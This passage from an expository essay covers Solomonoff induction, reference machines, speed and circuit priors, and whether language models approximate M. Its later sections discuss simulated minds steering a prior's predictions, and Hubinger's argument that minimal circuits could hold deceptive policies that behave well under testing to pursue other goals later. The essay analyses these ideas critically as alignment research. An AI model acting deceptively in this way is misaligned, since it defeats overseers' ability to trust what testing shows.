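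Müller interprets this physically. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, someone has to write its state as a string, perhaps listing the positions first or the velocities first. Each format is a renaming of the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail because of the same ambiguity. He proves this for his own method, and his argument that it holds for other methods is plausible. Switching between two ordinary formats takes little code, so the ambiguity would be small if we could exclude bizarre renamings. But excluding them requires a measure of how simple a renaming is, and that measure requires a reference machine.

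### A machine whose Omega no proof can reach

The choice of machine also affects what mathematicians can prove. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a program halts when its bits are chosen by coin tosses, and its value depends on the machine. Calude states that if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) prove only true statements of arithmetic, they determine only finitely many binary digits of Omega for any universal machine.

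How many digits of Omega ZFC can determine depends on the machine. It can determine the first digit for Müller's rigged machine, where the one-bit program halts, so Omega is at least 1/2 and its first digit is 1. The logician Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine a single digit. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) describes his method as a fixed-point construction, meaning that the machine's design refers to the machine itself. Roughly, the machine searches for a ZFC proof about a digit of its own Omega. If it found one, it would halt on enough additional programs to make the proved value wrong. Since ZFC proves no false statements of this kind, no such proof exists.

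The first digit of this Omega is 0, so Omega is below 1/2. Anyone can prove lower bounds on it by running programs until they halt, but ZFC cannot prove even this upper bound. *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* gives a stronger version. For any finite string of bits, there is a machine of Solovay's kind whose Omega begins with a 0 followed by that string, and ZFC can prove none of those digits.

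Calude suggests judging a machine's simplicity by what can be proved about it. One of his tests is whether Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove that the machine is universal. Some universal machines fail this test, but ZFC can prove almost nothing about the Omega of some that pass, so the test doesn't settle which machine to use.

### Does any such prior deserve to be called universal?

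Sterkenburg thinks not. He starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set in 1963 for a universal method of prediction: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can meet both, because a program can run any computable forecaster and always print a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. The output is a computable pattern that the forecaster never detects.

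M meets the first condition but not the second, and Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. One could still call M the best available compromise, since a computer can at least approximate it, but he replies that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts.

Sterkenburg is equally doubtful that the prior is objective. Choosing a reference machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing how much weight each hypothesis starts with, a choice every user of Bayes's rule faces. He also sees a problem with the fallback position that M is a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. For any computable prediction method, however bad, someone can design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation of M. Advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable method unless it comes with an argument for a particular machine.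 Such an argument, he writes, would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias, a set of assumptions about what the data will be like.

This seems right about close comparisons, but it is less damaging when two hypotheses differ by hundreds of thousands of bits. Steered programs and their rivals are a close comparison, since their estimated lengths differ by tens or hundreds of bits. Someone worried about steered programs could choose a machine on which those programs are long, but they would first need a reason to think the programs unlikely, and the invariance theorem doesn't provide one.

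## Do simplicity priors that can be computed avoid the problem?

No choice of reference machine makes M computable, so anyone who wants actual predictions has to use something weaker. Most proposals either limit how long a program may run or penalize running time as well as length. Both approaches might also reduce the influence of steered programs, which tend to be very slow.

### A cap on length and running time

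The simplest proposal is to run only programs of at most L bits, each for at most T steps. There are finitely many such programs, so a computer can run them all, discard those that don't fit the data, and calculate an exact prediction from the rest. Any program that has printed nothing after T steps is also discarded, so silent programs are no longer a problem.

The number of steps rises quickly with L. If L is 50 and T is a billion, there are about 2 × 10^15 programs and up to 2 × 10^24 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 26 days for that many steps. If L is 100, it would need about 80 trillion years.

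M counts the random bits that a program uses as part of the program's length. So under a 50-bit cap, no program would fit the data once it contained much more than 50 bits of noise. We can avoid this by treating each program as a forecaster that assigns a probability to the next bit, and applying the cap only to its code. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture of any such pool of forecasters has the same kind of guarantee as M. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a 50-bit program with weight 2^(−50) by at most 50 bits.

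But this guarantee compares the mixture only with forecasters within the caps, not with every computable forecaster. If the best forecaster within the caps gets 30% of the bits wrong, the mixture could also get about 30% wrong forever and still meet the guarantee.

The caps also don't separate honest programs from steered ones. If T is too small to simulate a universe's history, the cap excludes the steered programs, but it also excludes the program that simulates our universe and reads out the data. The predictions then come from cruder programs, such as compressed text and statistical rules. If T is large enough to include the program that simulates our universe, it also includes programs that simulate every other universe that runs as fast.

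The caps can also grow with the data. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a method of this kind by Vladimir Vovk. After n bits of data, a hypothesis may use code of length proportional to log n and run for, say, n³ steps. Vovk's method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. But the user has to choose the limit in advance, and a method that allows n³ steps may never learn a pattern that takes n⁴ steps to compute.

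### Charging for time

Levin proposed a measure of complexity with no fixed time limit:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂(steps that p takes to print x), over all programs p that print x

In Kt, doubling a program's running time counts the same as adding one bit to its length. This weighting comes from a natural way of searching for programs. In phase i, a computer runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length of p) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most i. Kt(x), rounded up, is therefore the number of the first phase in which the search finds x.

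Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and replaced M with a prior based on this search. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, postulates that the total probability of all strings that no program can compute within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t. He then defines the speed prior with a coin-tossing procedure. The machine starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever the allowance runs out, a coin toss either doubles it or ends the run. Whenever the machine needs a new bit of program, another toss supplies the bit, and the machine halves the allowance.

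Each bit of program therefore costs two tosses, one to choose it and one to win back the lost time. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program's weight in the speed prior is

2^(−2 × length) / steps

They also study a variant that penalizes length only once, with weight 2^(−length) / steps. Relative to length, Schmidhuber's version penalizes running time half as much as the variant does.

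### What the charge buys and what it costs

With M, the total log loss on a deterministic source never exceeds the length of the source's program. Under the variant, the limit also includes the logarithm of the running time. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, the limit rises only slightly, to about 1,040 bits after a million bits of data and 1,080 after a trillion. But if the program's running time doubles with each bit it prints, the limit grows by one bit for each bit of data, so it no longer guarantees better predictions than giving each bit a probability of one half.

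For sources that involve chance, Filan and colleagues show that the variant's expected number of extra errors grows no faster than √(n log n), provided a polynomial-time program can estimate the source's probabilities. They could not prove this bound for Schmidhuber's version and suspect that it does not hold there, because the double penalty for program bits also applies to the random bits.

Both priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, but hardly in practice. For n bits of data, the algorithm for Schmidhuber's version takes at least on the order of 2^(2n) steps in the worst case, which is about 10^60 for 100 bits. The algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, the first algorithm takes polynomial time and the second takes exponential time.

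The argument against a computable universal method, which goes back to Putnam, also shows that no polynomial-time program can calculate the variant's predictions. If one could, another polynomial-time program could always print the bit to which the first assigns the lower probability. A forecaster using the variant would then be wrong on every bit, but by the loss theorem it makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a polynomial-time program can print. Filan and colleagues observe that M and both speed priors share this limit, since each succeeds on a certain class of computable sequences and its own predictions therefore fall outside that class.

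### Is 400 bits enough to demote a world?

In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. The logarithm of 10^120 is 399, so a program that took that many steps would pay only about 400 bits for them. Here are the invented lengths for a million bits of typing again, with invented running times:

| Program | Length | Steps | Length + log time | Twice the length + log time |
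|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 200,000 | 10^7 | 200,023 | 400,023 |
| Our universe | 4,200 | 10^120 | 4,599 | 8,799 |
| Other universe that simulates ours | 3,700 | 10^130 | 4,132 | 7,832 |

Both universes still get far more weight than the stored text. A logarithmic penalty is too small to rule out world programs that save thousands of bits of code, but it matters more when the savings are small. Xu estimated the smallest inhabited world at 128 bits, and a 400-bit penalty would raise its total to 528. A quick 500-bit program that also fitted the data would then have more weight.

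Filan and colleagues prove a seemingly stronger result, that programs lose all their influence as the data grow if their running time grows faster than that of the fastest program. This result doesn't apply to a simulated universe that takes a fixed number of steps between keystrokes, however large that number is, because such a universe is slower than the fastest program only by a constant factor.

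The comparison between the two universes depends on the ratio of their running times. The other universe has to run until it produces inhabitants, who then have to simulate ours, with each simulated step taking several real ones. They may also have to search many universes for data worth imitating. All this slows the steered program, but the penalty for being a billion times slower is only 30 bits. To cancel a 500-bit lead under the variant, the program would have to be slower by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150. Under Schmidhuber's version, which penalizes length twice, the factor would have to be about 10^301.

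The inhabitants might even reduce the computing time. The program for our universe simulates every star, whereas intelligent beings could work out what matters to one typist and compute only that. An honest program could use the same shortcuts, but it would need extra code to describe them.

Penalties on running time are much more effective against long silent delays. A program that waits for the record six-state machine to halt before it starts printing would incur a penalty equal to the logarithm of a tower of towers of exponents, which is still far more than 200,000 bits. The beings could therefore no longer use a busy beaver to give themselves time to evolve, and would need a clock that runs for a reasonable time.

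Speed priors penalize programs for slow calculation between bits, but not for delaying a betrayal while they print correct bits. The program that prints a zero for each step of a busy beaver's run before switching to ones takes about n steps to print n zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes about as long, so the two receive almost the same time penalty.

### A bet about physics

The figure of 10^120 steps assumes that an ordinary computer can simulate our universe without a large loss of speed. Nobody knows how to do this in general for quantum physics. The obvious method must track 2^n numbers for n particles that can each be in two states, so the time penalty is at least n bits. For more than 200,000 such particles, the penalty would exceed the length of the stored text. The exact program for our universe would then rank below the text. It could also rank below an inhabited world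 that only approximated our physics, or an honest program that approximated our physics directly.

Schmidhuber accepts the consequences and turns them into predictions. He assumes that a computer generates our universe deterministically and that the speed prior, or a similar one, fixes the probabilities of its possible histories. He concludes that:

- The universe is unlikely to become many times older than it is now. The chance that it lasts 1,024 times as long as it has so far is at most about 1 in 1,024.
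- Events that look random come from a fast generator of pseudorandom numbers. He suggests looking for its pattern in the decay of neutrons.
- Large quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too much computation in parallel universes.

A large, reliable quantum computer would count against this use of the speed prior. Some of its assumptions can therefore be tested, which is an advantage over M. But anyone who adopts the prior only to keep simulated minds out of their predictions also has to accept its assumptions about physics.

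### Counting gates instead of bits

A circuit is a network of logic gates that each combine two bits into one. It has no loops, so each gate works once for each input, and a longer calculation needs more gates. If we measure simplicity by the number of gates, a calculation's running time no longer adds only its logarithm to its complexity. Simulating 10^120 steps in the obvious way takes at least 10^120 gates, whereas a million gates are more than enough to wire in the million bits of typing. This measure therefore rules out the simulated universes unless there is an enormous shortcut.

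The smallest circuit is also computable, because there are finitely many circuits of any given size and each one finishes. Checking them all is still hopeless in practice, since there are roughly 10^520 ways to wire up 100 gates.

In a 2018 post, *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain an agent with goals of its own. He had an informal reason to think it couldn't. If an agent inside a circuit predicts well only because this serves its plans, the circuit has to compute both the prediction and the fact that an accurate prediction would serve those plans. A circuit that left out the second computation would be smaller.

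Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this reasoning can fail. A deceptive policy, in this discussion, is one that behaves as its designers want while they are testing it, because this helps it pursue a different goal later. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Take a task that consists of many problems, such as finding a good strategy for whichever game the input describes. If there are 2^100 possible games, a small circuit can't contain a ready-made strategy for each.
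2. The smallest circuit for the whole task therefore contains a learning procedure, which searches for a good strategy for the game at hand.
3. For at least one of the games, the learning procedure settles on a deceptive strategy.
4. The smallest circuit for the whole task therefore produces deceptive behaviour on that game.

Christiano's reasoning doesn't apply directly, because the agent appears only when the learning procedure runs on a particular input, so it isn't a part of the circuit that can be removed. Removing the learning procedure would also remove the circuit's ability to play the other games.

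Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, questioned step 2. A circuit might recognise which kind of problem it has and use a built-in strategy for it, without learning anything. This works if a few strategies cover all the games, but it needs too many gates if every game requires its own. Step 3 assumes that the learning procedure in the smallest circuit has the same weaknesses as today's machine learning. The circuit could use a better procedure, perhaps one that itself prefers small circuits, but Christiano's question would then arise again for the circuits that procedure finds.

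Hubinger's result is conditional and includes no example of a deceptive minimal circuit, but it does show that strictly penalizing computation isn't enough by itself to prove that agents are absent. These agents would be strategies that a search found because they scored well, not inhabitants of a simulated universe.

### Neth's dilemma

Anyone who replaces M with a computable prior has to choose caps, or decide how to trade length against time. Neth argues that this choice undermines one of the main defences of M. Defenders of M reply to critics that users of different reference machines will come to agree as the data accumulate, and that a computer can at least approximate M. Neth thinks these two replies are incompatible.

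The first relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two people start with different priors, but neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Then each person's prior gives probability one to their predictions converging as they see more of the same data. Two versions of M on different machines meet this condition, because each always gives a string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

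Computable priors need not have this problem. By Putnam's argument, each one gives probability zero to a computable infinite sequence, the one that always continues with the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability. Two different priors may each give positive probability to the sequence that the other rules out in this way.

Neth's example uses two simple priors. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and if ties are broken in favour of zero, its blind spot is the sequence of all zeros. The other prior gives 100% probability to every bit being zero. If the data really are all zeros, the first prior always gives the next zero a probability of 50% and the second always gives it 100%, so they never get any closer. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one person's prior gives positive probability to something that another person's rules out, the first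 person must give some probability to the two of them becoming polarised. This means that the difference between their probabilities for some events approaches 100%.

The disagreement can arise because two people apply the same caps on different reference machines, or different caps on the same machine. To avoid this, we could require everyone to use approximations with the same blind spots, but that would rule out some computable patterns before any data arrived, and M's main attraction was that it rules out none. The defender therefore has to give up either the guarantee of agreement or the claim that anyone can use the method.

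People who use different caps could disagree about simulated minds. With the invented running times above, a cap of 10^125 steps admits our universe and excludes the one that simulates it, while a cap of 10^135 steps admits both. Whoever sets the cap has to decide, before seeing any data, whether the inhabitants of the other universe can have any influence.

### What a defender of M can reply

Neth considers a defender who replies that M contains their real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for calculating and reporting them. Two people's approximations could then disagree even when their beliefs do not. Neth answers that it is unclear what would make M anyone's real prior. A brain or a computer can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so the approximation is all it has.

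A defender could also settle for a more limited form of agreement. If two capped mixtures both contain the true source, and that source involves no chance, then each mixture's total loss is finite by the guarantee for pools of forecasters. Both mixtures therefore converge on the correct predictions, so they end up agreeing. They can disagree forever only if at least one of them leaves out the source of the data. This seems to be the best reply, since most practical users care about a limited range of patterns. But a defender who gives it concedes Neth's main point, because the users have to agree beforehand on which patterns to include.

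A third reply is to keep raising the caps as computers improve, so that the approximation approaches M in the limit. But if a program decides when to raise them, the whole procedure is itself a computable prior with its own blind spot. If people decide by some process that no program could imitate, it is unclear whether the method is still computable.

Finally, the defender could accept that every prior contains substantive assumptions. Subjective Bayesians, who treat a prior as an expression of personal belief, never claimed to have a universal prior. Neth points out that they already accept that priors contain such assumptions and have no reason to worry about the dilemma.

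### Do language models approximate M?

Some recent papers present neural networks as practical approximations to Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates M and that the model's predictions approximate the predictions of M. Their construction goes like this:

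1. Use the trained model to compress a text x. Words that the model expects take few bits, and surprising ones take more.
2. Write a program that contains the model, the compressed text, the number of words to decode and a seed for a random number generator. It decompresses x and then uses the model to continue the text.
3. Since the model no longer changes after training, move it out of the program and into the reference machine.
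4. Add up 2^(−length) over all the seeds. This sum is the approximate prior for x.

The sum is at most M(x) on a suitable machine, and it rises as the model gets better at compressing x. Wan and Mei get a prediction by dividing the sums for successive texts. A factor cancels in the division, which leaves the model's own prediction.

This proves less than it seems to, because the construction returns whatever predictions it is given and so works for any computable forecaster that can compress text, even a bad one. It also doesn't limit how far the sum falls below M(x). The third step keeps the program short by building the model's parameters into the reference machine. On an ordinary machine, the program would have to include them. The smallest model in the paper's experiments has 3 billion parameters, which come to 48 billion bits if each takes 16 bits. The construction is an example of Sterkenburg's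 more general observation that any computable method counts as an approximation of M on some machine.

People often show a model a few worked examples before asking it to classify a text, and the paper's main experiments test a practical suggestion about which examples to use. Wan and Mei compared ten examples for which the model had given the correct label a low probability with ten for which it had given a high one. They used four models and three tasks: detecting spam, recognising emotions and sorting news. The low-confidence examples gave better results in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was on spam, from 76.6% to 90.1% accuracy with the smallest Qwen model, and the smallest was 0.1 percentage points. Using low-confidence examples may be useful advice, but the results would make sense under many theories of learning, and the experiments don't test whether the models resemble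 M.

Sterkenburg discusses a more direct measurement from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Each function gives a yes or no answer for every possible input of a few bits. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^(−complexity). The result hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since the network can represent every hypothesis but strongly favours simple ones.

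Sterkenburg finds the measurement interesting but the comparison unhelpful. Complexity here is measured with Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method that shortens text by exploiting repeated passages. Every forecaster has a corresponding compression method and favours whatever that method makes short, so a match with Lempel–Ziv reveals a particular bias, not a universal one. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data this bias suits.

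The choice of compression method also matters for simulated minds. The binary digits of π are simple for M, but a compressor that looks for repeats finds almost none in them. The output of a simulated world could be just as hard to compress this way. A preference for functions that are simple by this measure is therefore no evidence of a preference for world programs. Ordinary networks also have a built-in time limit. A language model with 3 billion parameters performs roughly 6 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces, which is too few to simulate the history of a universe.

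### The wrong prior

Christiano thinks neural networks share a fault with M, and this concerns him more than whether they resemble it. In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), he argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, one that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. As a result, networks need more data than they should and sometimes generalise in ways that we wouldn't accept.

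He thinks this could also favour the wrong kind of hypothesis. A broad prior can contain a good set of beliefs directly, as a program that states them, or indirectly, as a program that contains a reasoner who holds them. If the direct statement is long in the prior's language, the indirect program may be shorter, as with the detour through exec in Xu's python^10. The reasoner can then predict better than the direct hypotheses and gain weight, and it may have goals of its own. Christiano believes this is how minds inside programs come to dominate M, and suspects that something similar could happen in neural networks.

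That this problem arises in networks is a conjecture, and the examples Wan and Mei selected and the random functions Mingard and colleagues counted are not evidence for or against it. A network wouldn't have to simulate a universe, only contain something that reasons about its situation and has aims. A limit on running time or a penalty for each step disfavors such a reasoner, but a few billion operations per word might be enough to run one.

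Christiano proposes improving the prior itself. People would judge how plausible different background assumptions are and how well the data fit them, and a machine would search for the assumptions that do best by those judgements. A network would then learn to predict what people would conclude from these assumptions in new cases. If this worked, a good hypothesis would no longer have to work by simulating someone else's mind. But the assumptions could fill a text far too long for anyone to read, so people would need other machines to help them judge it, and those machines would already have to be trustworthy.
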